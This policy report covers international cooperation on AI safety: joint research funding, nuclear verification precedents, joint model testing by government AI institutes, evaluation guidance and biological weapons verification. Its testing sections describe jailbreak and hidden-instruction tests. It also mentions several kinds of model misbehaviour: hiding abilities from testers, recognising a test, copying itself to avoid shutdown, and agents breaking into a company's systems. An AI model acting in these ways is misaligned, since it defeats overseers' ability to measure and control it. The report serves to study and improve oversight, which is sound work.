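If every country gets its money back, A loses three projects that reviewers placed in the top twenty, and C, D and E each gain one from outside the top twenty. If a top-twenty project is worth 10 points and each replacement is worth 6, the programme's total value falls from 200 points to 188, a loss of 6%.

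Full payback is worthwhile if it keeps enough money in the programme. Each million dollars withdrawn means one fewer top-twenty project, a loss of 10 points, so full payback makes sense when it prevents the loss of more than $1.2 million. If only E threatens to leave, the others should let it go, because the remaining $19 million would buy 190 points, compared with 188 under full payback. If D threatens to leave with its $2 million, full payback is better, because the total would otherwise fall to 180 points.

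The answer depends on the quality of the replacements. If they were worth only 1 point each, payback would lose 27 points and would make sense only if it saved more than $2.7 million. Reviewers can't measure quality this precisely, but they can usually say whether the next proposals on a small country's list are nearly as good as the winners or a waste of money.

The effect of a government leaving also depends on what it would do with its money. If C, D and E left and spent their $6 million on their own best scientists, they would fund the same six projects as under full payback. A and B would have $14 million for their own top-twenty projects. Together the five would still fund seventeen top-twenty projects and three weaker ones, the same as with full payback. A common pot with full payback therefore funds the same research as separate national programmes but requires more meetings. It is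 worthwhile only if the governments would otherwise spend the money on something else, or if joint review improves the choice of projects.

A partial guarantee is often the best compromise. If each country is guaranteed at least half of what it paid, only E falls short, so the programme replaces one project, scores 196 and keeps all five members. Britain negotiated a similar guarantee when it rejoined Horizon Europe in 2024, and gets compensation if its scientists win much less than it pays in. The European Space Agency goes much further and awards industrial contracts roughly in proportion to each member's payments. That is easier to defend for a space agency, since its members joined partly to build up their own industries.

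The case for awarding grants on merit is stronger for research on extreme risks, because a working safeguard is a public good whichever country invented it. Country E's finance minister may still need to show parliament that one grant went to local researchers.

### Ownership, security, publication and exit

After agreeing how to choose projects, members have to decide who owns the results and who may use them. The Alignment Project lets researchers own what they invent but takes a free, worldwide licence to use it, which it can pass on to others. This is a sensible default for safety research because a university keeps its incentive to develop the idea, and a government can give a new safeguard to every AI developer without negotiating a price. Companies, unlike other recipients, may receive venture capital in exchange for a share in the business. A government that joins such a fund should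 ask whether the licence also covers those companies' inventions, since an investor may want the safeguard to stay exclusive.

Security review needs more care than the project's published rules provide for. The rules mainly describe checks that an applicant is a real, solvent and honest organisation, although applicants may face other checks. Researchers of any nationality can apply, and the project accepts work on both new threats and defences. Some of that work could be dangerous if published. For example, a team studying how models hide their abilities from testers might discover a method that works on every major model.

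Publication rules must cover the same discovery. The Alignment Project decides publication restrictions case by case, depending on the funder. It has about sixteen funders, so a young researcher cannot be sure that a year's work will be published. A joint programme could do better by publishing everything unless a reviewer objects in writing to a specific passage within 30 days. The researcher in the example would tell developers first, give them perhaps 90 days to fix the weakness, and then publish. Reviewers should check each project before the award and again before publication, because the most dangerous results are often unexpected.

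Governments tend to leave the rules for withdrawal until the end of negotiations, when everybody is tired and on good terms. The ITER agreement is a useful model. It allows any member except the host to withdraw once the agreement has been in force for ten years, but the departing member still owes its share of the construction cost. Without such a rule, one departure would leave part of the machine unfunded. A grant programme can have looser rules, but each government should pay for a grant's full term when the award is made. Otherwise, if A left the five-country programme halfway through, the programme would lose up to $5 million, and projects in countries that had kept their commitments would be stranded.

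The grants also need rules for ending them early. The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, so it can stop funding a failing project before all the money is spent, and it can ask for a partial refund. Payment in arrears is hard on small organisations that have no savings to cover salaries, so the Alignment Project can make them one payment in advance. It also ends the agreement if a researcher moves to another university, which seems unnecessarily strict.

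### Research between rivals

Rival governments rarely pay into a common fund. Three programmes from the nuclear field show what they can do instead, and each handled secrets differently.

#### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Fourteen years later neither had ratified the treaty, largely because they couldn't agree on how to measure an explosion. The Soviet side trusted seismometers, which record the shaking from far away. The Reagan administration wanted to use CORRTEX, in which engineers put a cable down a hole near the bomb and time how fast the shock wave crushes it. CORRTEX is more direct, but it requires each country to let foreign scientists work close to its test explosions.

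The American and Soviet governments decided to try both methods on real nuclear explosions. Soviet scientists brought their instruments to Nevada for an American test on 17 August 1988, and American scientists took theirs to Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, for a Soviet test on 14 September. Each side measured both explosions. The experiment was unusually well defined for international research, with a single question, two fixed dates and a result that anyone could check.

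The joint work led to new verification rules, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1990. The rules allowed both methods, and the treaty came into force that December. They saw little use, because the Soviet Union had carried out its last test in October 1990 and the United States stopped testing in 1992. The personal contact between weapons scientists had a more lasting effect. People who had spent their careers guessing about each other had worked together for months, and some of them helped to start the exchanges between Los Alamos and Sarov.

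#### Britain and Norway on dismantling warheads

From 2007, Britain and Norway studied how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that another country had dismantled a warhead. This is difficult because the inspectors must not learn how the warhead works. If they did, Britain would be giving away secrets, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it to help other countries make nuclear weapons.

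In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the researchers rehearsed an inspection using a harmless radioactive source in place of a warhead. They invented two countries and swapped roles, so that Norwegians played the nuclear power and Britons played the inspectors. The two sides also designed an "information barrier" together, a sealed instrument that measures radiation from an object and shows only a green or red light, depending on whether the object matches an agreed description. Engineers from both countries worked on every part, so neither side had to trust a device the other had built.

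Britain and Norway showed that inspectors could follow an object through dismantlement using seals, cameras and escorted visits. They did not find a fully satisfactory way to prove that the object was a real warhead. The work later continued in a larger group with the United States and Sweden, but no treaty yet requires such inspections. Because Britain and Norway are allies, their research is better evidence about the techniques than about whether rivals would accept them. The idea of a device that shows only a green or red light is still promising for AI, where one country might want to confirm that another's model had passed a safety test without seeing the model or the test questions.

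#### Jobs for Soviet weapons scientists

When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of people who knew how to make nuclear, chemical and biological weapons were left with almost no income. Western governments feared that Iran or North Korea would hire them. In 1992 the United States, the EU, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. It began work in 1994 and paid these scientists to do civilian research.

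Each proposal needed approval from the government of the country it came from, so Russia could keep sensitive work out. The governments funding the centre then chose which projects to support. The centre paid wages directly to scientists, tax-free, so institute directors and tax officials could not take a share. Over the years it supported tens of thousands of people.

Nobody can know how many scientists would otherwise have gone to work abroad. The best available evidence is a survey of 602 Russian scientists by Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber, published in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and those who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. Survey answers may not match what people do, and scientists who won grants may already have been different from the rest. But the result suggests that the grants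 helped, and wages of a few hundred dollars a month were cheap compared with the danger.

The centre's work in Russia ended as much because of its success as because of politics. By 2010 Russia could pay its own scientists and saw the programme as humiliating and a possible source of leaks. Russia announced that it would leave and did so in 2015. The centre moved to Kazakhstan, where it still works with other former Soviet countries. A programme that one side sees as charity probably needs to become a partnership of equals before the poorer side recovers.

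All three programmes avoided pooling their funds, and the participants in each decided at the start exactly what the other side could see. An American and a Chinese laboratory that wanted to work together on AI safety could most easily follow the first two programmes, by starting with one measurement they disagree about.

### Signs that a programme is failing

Research often disappoints, so a few failed projects are no cause for alarm. A programme in which every project succeeds is probably funding work that was too easy. These signs are more worrying:

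- **The list of winners matches the list of payments every year.** Members are sharing out money and have stopped choosing projects.
- **The central team finds a fault but can't order anyone to fix it.** ITER had this problem, and a reserve fund under the director's control is a partial remedy.
- **A promised round of grants doesn't open and nobody explains why.** Good researchers will move to a field with steadier funding.
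- **Papers wait months for security clearance.** Either the reviewers have no deadline or the members never agreed on what was secret.
- **Results concern models that developers have already withdrawn.** The grants are too long, or the researchers can't get access to current models.
- **One funder pays so much that the others avoid projects it might dislike.** A cap on any single contribution would help, and so would a published list of rejected proposals that reviewers had rated highly.
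- **After two years, no official or developer can name a result they have used.** The members should ask the intended users what they need before they issue another call.

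## Testing AI models together

Joint research takes years, and officials also need to know what today's models can do. Bodies from nine countries and the EU test models together in the Network: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, six months after governments at the Seoul summit agreed to link their institutes. *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet from NIST, which houses the American institute, mentions a joint statement on risk assessments and more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content.

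Joint testing lets institutes divide work that none could easily do alone, such as checking a model's answers in ten languages. It also shows whether two institutes that test the same model get the same result. If they don't, a minister can't tell whether a model that failed a test abroad would also fail at home.

The members completed three joint exercises in their first year:

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
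|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaders** | United States, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore for leaks and fraud, UK for hacking |
| **Models tested** | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two for leaks and fraud and two for hacking, all unnamed |
| **Languages** | 14, in one of the tests | 10 | 9, for leaks and fraud |
| **Tasks** | Public tests of maths, reading and knowledge | Up to 699 prompts in each language | 156 in each language, plus 119 hacking tasks |
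| **Attempts at each task** | Not stated | One | One, or ten for hacking |

The scores are now history, because developers have since released much stronger models. What the institutes learned about testing has lasted better.

### Three teams and one maths test

For the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes chose Llama-3.1 405B, an open model they could all run without negotiating access with its developer. Their specialists met weekly in October and November 2024. They gave the model public tests it was likely to do well on, because they wanted to learn about the process of testing together.

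One test consisted of maths problems for schoolchildren. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet their scores at first differed by more than five percentage points. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams shared their code, read each other's logs, and traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much the model could write before the software cut it off. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

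The gap in scores on a reading test arose because the American testers chose to spend extra time improving their instructions. The model scored 82.7 in their test, while the same model scored 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's with basic instructions. None of the testers made a mistake, but if a law had imposed extra duties on any model that scored above 80, this one would have faced those duties in only one of the three countries. Governments that want common thresholds will therefore have to agree on how much effort testers should put into getting a model's best performance.

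The Americans also tested the model in fourteen languages. It did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have hurt its performance in other languages. Other members suggested working with native speakers, and the next exercise involved them.

### Grading in ten languages

In the second exercise, the institutes tested whether a model that refuses harmful requests in English also refuses them in other languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran the tests and sent the answers to the other institutes, whose staff marked each one as acceptable or not. A third AI model also marked the answers, because human marking is slow and expensive.

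*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. Jailbreaking results were particularly poor in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. However, English was not always the safest language. On privacy, one model scored about 14 points lower in English than in its best other language.

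The AI judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. Its most common mistake was to accept an answer because it contained a warning. For example, one prompt asked whether someone could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model advised consulting a lawyer but also explained what a laboratory would need. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human marker rejected it because it still helped. A developer who used only the AI judge would have thought the model safer than it was.

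### Testing agents

AI agents plan a task and carry it out with software tools, so testers have to examine what an agent does as well as what it writes. The third exercise, finished in July 2025, covered leaks of personal data, fraud and hacking. Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise. But the British-led team used an American version of one hacking test, so some cooperation continued through shared software.

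*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members divided the work on leaks and fraud. They collected tasks from public tests and rewrote questions as orders, so that "how can I do this?" became "do this for me". Programmers wrote imitation tools that appeared to send money or post messages but had no real effect. The institutes translated the tasks and tools, and Singapore ran everything. Human markers then labelled the results without seeing the verdicts of two AI judges, an improvement on the previous exercise.

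The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller one passed 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. Even the highest of these rates was below that of the worst category in the second exercise. This suggests that safeguards designed for conversation protect less well when a model can take actions, though the comparison is loose because the models and tasks had also changed.

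A model could fail a task without causing harm, by refusing a harmless request or failing to get its tools to work, and such failures were common. The Canadian markers saw that incompetence could also make a model look safe. When a file contained a hidden malicious instruction, the models scored better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were not competent enough in Farsi to carry out the instruction. The markers expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more competent. A government that took the Farsi score as evidence of good safeguards would underestimate the risk from later models.

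The sample was also small. With 156 tasks and a pass rate near 46%, chance alone could move the result by about 8 points either way, so most differences between languages mean little. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the two AI judges disagreed with human markers 23% and 28% of the time on average. The judges were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans.

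#### Ten attempts at hacking

For the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open models 119 tasks, in which an agent had to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Each agent had ten attempts at every task. In the easier of the two sets of tasks, one model had both successes and failures on 57% of the tasks, and the other did on 49%. A single attempt would therefore have been weak evidence of whether a model could do many of these tasks.

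The testers also found faults in their own test setup. A search for error messages suggested that 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's had run into a problem such as a broken file or a missing service. One task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The published success rates are therefore probably too low, although better models might have found a way around such faults.

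The report found that doubling the amount of text the models could process on each attempt hardly helped them, but UK AISI has since published evidence that letting models process more text does raise their success rates on hacking tasks. The report also contradicts itself about temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Its detailed analysis says that higher temperatures hurt one model's performance, while its summary says they hurt the other's. Any institute that wants to copy the settings should ask for the logs.

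The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page on the exercise, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), confirms that the members mainly wanted to improve testing methods rather than rank models. They did improve the methods, but none of the three exercises tested whether a model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon.

### A new name

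Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and dropped the word "safety" from the Network's name. The United Kingdom became its coordinator. An announcement from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, describes a "re-focus" on the science of measuring and testing AI. In it, AI minister Kanishka Narayan argues that people will adopt AI only if they trust it.

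One reading is that governments were retreating from safety. Hersey and Yoo (2025) point out in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* that the Network was following others in dropping the word. Britain's AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute that February, and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a few months later. In 2026 a consortium of about 280 organisations that advises the American agency also dropped "safety" from its name. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* connects this to the Trump administration's preference for innovation. CAISI says it is staying in the Network to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence (NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus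 Areas* (2026)).

The other reading is that the Network gained a firmer technical base. Three of the world's best-equipped institutes had needed weeks of shared debugging to agree on a score on school maths problems, so they had good reason to fix their methods before making claims about catastrophic risks. A technical programme was also easier for the US government to support, and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, calls the Network one of the summit series' "most tangible policy innovations".

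Both readings are partly true. The old name overstated the work, since the first exercise under it produced no safety findings. Some work on severe risks has continued through the changes of name, such as a group on chemical and biological security in the American consortium. But all three exercises took place before the Network was renamed, and its main published work since then has been general guidance. A joint exercise on dangerous capabilities that included the United States would be good evidence against the retreat.

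### The 2026 guidance, step by step

In February 2026 the members published a short list of points they agreed on. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* includes clear objectives, repeatable methods, estimates of uncertainty and findings that non-specialists can understand. The members published fuller guidance in July, when they met in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is mainly for outside testers who use existing tests with automatic grading.

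Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model can find flaws in the software that runs power stations. Testers who followed the guidance would go through these steps:

1. **Purpose.** They write down why they are testing. If the energy ministry has to decide whether to warn power companies, the test should be hard enough to show when a warning is needed.
2. **Construct.** They define exactly what they want to measure, such as "finding known types of flaw in control software". This excludes attacking a power station, so a high score wouldn't show that the model can do that. They then check whether an existing test fits the definition, and whether the model could have seen the answers in training.
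3. **Protocol.** They fix the procedure. Every model should face the same grading rules, but the instructions may vary if the aim is to find out the best each model can do. This partly settles the disagreement over the reading test in 2024, because testers must now say which aim they have.
4. **Capability elicitation.** They adjust the instructions and settings until the model performs at the level they want to measure, keeping a record of what they tried. Otherwise they may mistake a badly worded question for a lack of ability.
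5. **Logs.** They keep the model's full inputs and outputs, the judge's reasoning, the version of the model and all the settings. They start with small runs to catch faults, and read the transcripts for signs that the model cheated, for example by looking up the answers online.

The most useful rule, in the fourth step, is that testers should not adjust their instructions on the questions used for the final score, because doing so will inflate it. The guidance suggests using two to five questions for a first look, 70–80% for adjustments and 20–30% for the final test.

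This makes the results less precise when questions are scarce. A test with 200 questions might use 4 for the first look and 150 for adjustments, which leaves 46. If the model gets half of those right, its true score could be about 14 percentage points higher or lower. The guidance gives the percentages as a rule of thumb, and an institute with few questions should probably use fewer of them for adjustments.

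The guidance doesn't explain how to write a new test or interpret a result. It also leaves out the kinds of testing that bear most directly on extreme risk:

| Left out | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents** | Can the model carry out a long task with tools? | Breaking into a company's network |
| **Safeguard tests** | Can a determined user get round its refusals? | Disguising a request about a toxin |
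| **Propensities** | How often does it misbehave when it has the chance? | Copying itself to avoid a shutdown |
| **Uplift studies** | How much more can people do with the model than with a search engine? | Novices attempting laboratory work |

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) refers readers to other organisations' guides on agents and uplift studies, though the Network may cover more of these subjects later. Starting with automatic tests was reasonable, since new testers are likely to run those first. The paper promises particular attention to agents next, which is the right priority because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the same month the guidance appeared.

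### Sharing methods and keeping the questions secret

The members agree that others should be able to repeat a test, but publishing a test for biological weapons could help somebody make them. Canada's institute proposed a compromise called "selective disclosure", in which testers publish why and how they ran a test but withhold dangerous details, such as the questions on weapons and hacking and the tricks that defeated a model's safeguards. Withholding the questions also keeps the test useful, because a developer could train a model on published questions and raise its score without making it more capable.

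Under this rule, an institute might announce that virologists wrote 120 questions about handling viruses, that two experts graded each answer, and that the model outscored most graduate students. Other scientists could judge whether the method was sensible, but they could not check the questions for faults. Some questions would probably be faulty, given the earlier case of the misnamed file.

A second institute could reduce that problem by testing the same model with its own secret questions, as American and Chinese testers could do with an open model. Similar results would give each government more confidence in its own questions. Close allies can also let a few specialists with security clearances read each other's questions. Rivals would probably share only methods, such as the advice on testing that Bessent has proposed exchanging with China.

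### Agreements between two institutes

Testing a model before its release requires even more trust, because the developer has to give both institutes early access. Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on joint testing in April 2024. That autumn, the UK AISI and US AISI tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October. According to their account, specialists from both institutes had access for a "limited period" and shared their findings with the company. The institutes published a similar joint test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024.

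These tests dealt more directly with extreme risks than the Network's exercises did, since they covered skills such as biology and hacking. Two institutes with experienced staff can also keep up with a company's schedule, which nine institutes translating tasks into eight languages can't do. But access depended on the developer's consent, and a short test gives staff little time to draw out a model's full capabilities. A low score on a rushed test may therefore reflect the lack of time more than the model's abilities.

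Britain's institute also announced a partnership with Canada's before the Seoul summit in May 2024 (UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*). Such agreements are voluntary, and nobody has to announce when work under them stops. The British and American institutes have both changed their names and priorities, so a memorandum from 2024 may no longer describe what they do.

The British and American institutes wrote a paper together in 2026 on how to analyse test logs, so they still cooperate on methods. Canada is helping to fund Britain's Alignment Project. Neither fact shows that the partners still test unreleased models together. An official who needs to know could ask when they last did so, which model they tested, and whether staff saw each other's results before publication.

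### What a result can tell a government

A test is better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If a model breaks into a realistic copy of a hospital's network, officials know it can do so under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack the skill, but poor instructions, a broken tool or ending the test too early could also explain the failure.

The model may also have recognised that it was being tested. In the third exercise, one agent produced a false identity and filled in an application for a US social security number, but it also described the task as an exercise and advised responsible use of such simulations, so testers could see that it had recognised the simulation. The 2026 guidance warns that a model may recognise a test without any sign of this in its output, and that measuring such recognition is an unsolved problem. Good behaviour in a test is therefore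 weak evidence that a model will behave well when it appears to be unobserved.

A single test can understate the risk from a model because attackers can try again. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. A tester who runs it once will probably see it fail, but over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. When attackers can easily repeat a task, governments should ask for the chance of success over repeated attempts.

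Rare behaviour is much harder to find. If an agent does something disastrous in one run out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of catching it. Testers would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance, and a popular agent might do that many tasks in a morning. More runs alone won't solve this, so testers also have to look for situations where the behaviour is more likely.

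Even a clear test result doesn't give the probability of a catastrophe. A model that answers hard questions about viruses has knowledge that would be useful to a terrorist, but the terrorist would still need materials, practical skill and time. To estimate the risk from a test score, a government needs a step-by-step account of how the disaster would happen, like those Willis and colleagues used, and has to work out which steps the model makes easier. The Network's members have not agreed on whether tests should start from such an account. Tests for extreme risks probably should, because it is hard for a government to act on a score that isn't tied to a step in a plausible disaster.

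A test result also applies only to the version and settings the institute tested. A developer can improve the model a month later, and users of an open model can remove its safeguards in an afternoon. A government that relies on a test should decide which changes require a new test.

France's institute advises testers with limited resources to ask first what decision their work will inform and what result would change that decision. Ministers could agree in advance how to respond to the results of a joint test, as they could for a scientific panel's findings. For instance, they might agree that every member's cyber agency will get the results within two days if a model completes more than a third of the hardest hacking tasks within ten attempts.

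## Coordinating on biological risks

If a joint test showed that an AI model could guide a novice towards a dangerous pathogen, its developer could strengthen the safeguards, but governments would still depend on the companies that sell DNA and the laboratories that handle germs. Governments have worked together on biological risks for much longer than on AI. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, and The Washington Times (2025) puts its membership at 189 states. But no international body checks whether those states obey it.

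The convention defines a weapon by its purpose. Members may not develop or keep germs and toxins of types or in amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The same virus can therefore be legal or illegal to keep, depending on what it is for. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory may look alike, even from the inside. According to a Pacific Forum policy brief, legitimate pharmaceutical and medical research can hide weapons work.

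The Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit in Geneva whose few staff organise meetings and collect members' yearly forms on laboratories and outbreaks. The treaty banning chemical weapons, by comparison, has an organisation in The Hague with several hundred staff, including inspectors. A member of the biological convention that suspects another of cheating can call a meeting or complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto. Lentzos (2025), in *Statement on Biological Weapons*, told the UN that the convention still lacked a formal verification mechanism after half a century.

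The convention may have done more good than this suggests. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that biological weapons never became widespread, though many people had feared they would, and gives the convention much of the credit. But such weapons are also hard to control and may infect the attacker's own troops, so it is difficult to say how much the convention contributed.

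### How the verification talks failed

In the early 1990s, governments learned that the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale and that Iraq had also made biological weapons. In 1995, members began negotiating a protocol that would be a binding addition to the treaty. By the spring of 2001, the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a draft of about 200 pages. Under the draft, governments would declare their most relevant sites, such as biodefence laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would visit some of these sites at random and could also investigate suspected breaches.

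The United States rejected the draft protocol that July and said that further changes would not save it. American officials argued that a country could cheat by working at an undeclared site or cleaning up before a visit, so the protocol would catch few violators. They also argued that visitors might learn drug companies' secrets or discover weaknesses in American defences against biological attack. Finally, they feared that the protocol would weaken export controls, which some developing countries wanted to limit.

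European governments and other supporters replied that the protocol could be useful without catching every violator. They argued that governments could compare declarations with their own intelligence, and that hosts could cover sensitive equipment during visits. They also pointed out that chemical companies already underwent inspections.

A simple example shows why both sides had a point. Suppose a country declares 200 sites, one of which hides weapons work, and inspectors visit ten of them at random each year. They have a 5% chance of visiting that site in a given year and about a 40% chance of visiting it at least once in ten years. Even then they might see nothing suspicious, and they would never visit an undeclared site. But a government that has to prepare a cover story for every possible visit must tell more people about the weapons work, and any of them could reveal it.

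The other governments did not go ahead without the United States. Few wanted to open their laboratories to inspection while the country with the largest biotechnology industry stayed out, and several had objections of their own that they did not have to defend once the United States had refused. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the review conference broke up without a result.

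### The Working Group

In 2022 diplomats set up a Working Group to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. It covers seven topics: international cooperation, advances in science, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national laws, help for a country that suffers an attack, and the convention's organisation and finances. The US government welcomed the decision, although it had wanted more, according to EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*.

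Members also want two new bodies, one to give scientific advice and one to help countries get training and equipment for peaceful biology. In the first, experts serving in a personal capacity would review new research and report to governments every year, and temporary groups could study particular subjects, such as AI. CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) reports that the chairman based this body's reporting powers on those of the chemical weapons treaty's advisory board. The second body would have a small steering group and a trust fund. Many developing countries care more about the second body, and negotiators have drafted the two texts to match, so that neither group of countries gets its preferred body before the other does.

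Progress has been slow. CBW Events' *A visit from the High Representative and a modest change of pace* (2025) reports that delegates had reached page 15 of a 29-page draft by the end of the fourth day of a five-day session in December 2025. The session ended without their adopting it. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) describes how the annual meeting of member states opened the following Monday and closed the same day after Russia objected to its procedure. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia.

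The group met again in February and August 2026. At the August session the Brazilian chairman, Frederico Meyer, used a draft in which green marked text that delegates had formally accepted and yellow marked text they had accepted only in private consultations. He had hoped they would quickly accept the yellow text formally, but several delegations objected in the full meeting to wording they had accepted in private. He sent everybody home early on the first day to "think about if they want to be serious".

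By the end of that week, 93.5% of the text was green or yellow. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because even the green paragraphs lapse if members don't accept the whole report. The remaining text also contains some of the oldest quarrels. These were among the main disputes in August:

| Subject | What divides the members |
|---|---|
| **Trade** | Some importing countries want to challenge a refusal to sell them equipment; exporters want to decide for themselves |
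| **Verification** | The United States questioned language on legally binding measures; India wanted any arrangement to treat all members equally |
| **Money** | The United States objected to contributions from donors that are not member states, such as the EU; the Netherlands said it was unlikely to pay if the EU could not |
| **Ethics for scientists** | China wanted the report to acknowledge guidelines drafted in Tianjin; the United States wanted to delete them |
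| **Decisions** | Members disagree over whether the new bodies must also work by consensus |

Iran and Russia had raised the objections in other recent sessions, and the week before this session their ministers promised to cooperate more closely on the convention. But only the American delegation opposed outside donors, and only it refused a compromise on the geographical and gender balance of the scientific experts. When the United States and Iran both asked for more time on a different paragraph, Meyer said it was funny to see them agree. Members accepted that paragraph the same afternoon.

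The working group's tenth session, the last before its mandate expires, runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session* (2026). A review conference follows in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said he was optimistic but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Meyer wants the 2027 conference to be able to put the decisions into effect at once, because the next one isn't until 2032.

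If the session fails, some delegates would consider moving the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. The protocol would suit investigations of alleged attacks, but it does not promise help with peaceful biology, so many developing countries would have less reason to take part. Governments that mainly want scientific advice could appoint a panel without a treaty, as they did for the International AI Safety Report, and let others join later.

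### A promise of AI verification

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ...". This was a surprise because the US government had avoided the subject of verification since 2001. Russia called the proposal "brilliant", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Fluegel (2025) urged diplomats to worry less about the technical details and use the political opening in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*.

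The United States never provided the details. In October it told a UN committee that it wanted to develop a "suite" of trustworthy tools for enforcement, verification and implementation (United States, 2025), a less ambitious goal than a single system. In December it held a lunchtime event in Geneva, where the main speaker was Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control. According to the flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (United States, 2025), the event would answer the question "What exactly is AI?"

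*A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2026), by a blogger who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, is a harsh account of the event. DiNanno listed uses for AI such as helping governments fill in their yearly forms, monitoring supply chains, flagging worrying research and improving checks on DNA orders. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph but didn't connect it to AI. Officials from three other departments spoke about vaccines and disease monitoring, and sidestepped a campaigner's questions about how anybody would test such a system. The United States submitted no working paper.

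CBW Events was slightly more positive, taking DiNanno's presence as a sign of high-level political attention. But its daily reports on the August 2026 session record American doubts about binding language and don't mention an AI verification system. Unless the United States presents a plan in December, it would be fair to treat the proposal as a speech with little effect.

Even a good system would face two problems. The first is political, because AI cannot supply a verification regime that the members have not agreed to, as Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* observes. AI might still help members compare the information they already exchange. The second is false alarms. Suppose a system examines data on 10,000 laboratories, five of which do secret weapons work. If it flags four of the five and wrongly flags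 1% of the rest, the list will have about 104 laboratories, about 100 of them innocent. Someone would have to visit them all, but the convention has no inspectors.

BioWatch, a US programme that samples city air for signs of a biological attack, often raised alarms over harmless natural microbes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) says these false alarms undermined trust in the system. Falsely accusing a rival's laboratory would do more damage than a false alarm at home. Annett (2026), in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, therefore wants systems that outsiders can audit, with humans making the final judgement.

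As a modest first step, a few willing governments could all use the same AI software to translate their past yearly declarations, compare them with published research and list any discrepancies. They would learn how many of these were clerical errors before anyone relied on the method to accuse a rival.

### The Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Organization's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after three years of talks that began during COVID. It covers both natural outbreaks and those people cause, and is separate from the rule that requires states to report outbreaks quickly. Countries cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them (Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026)).

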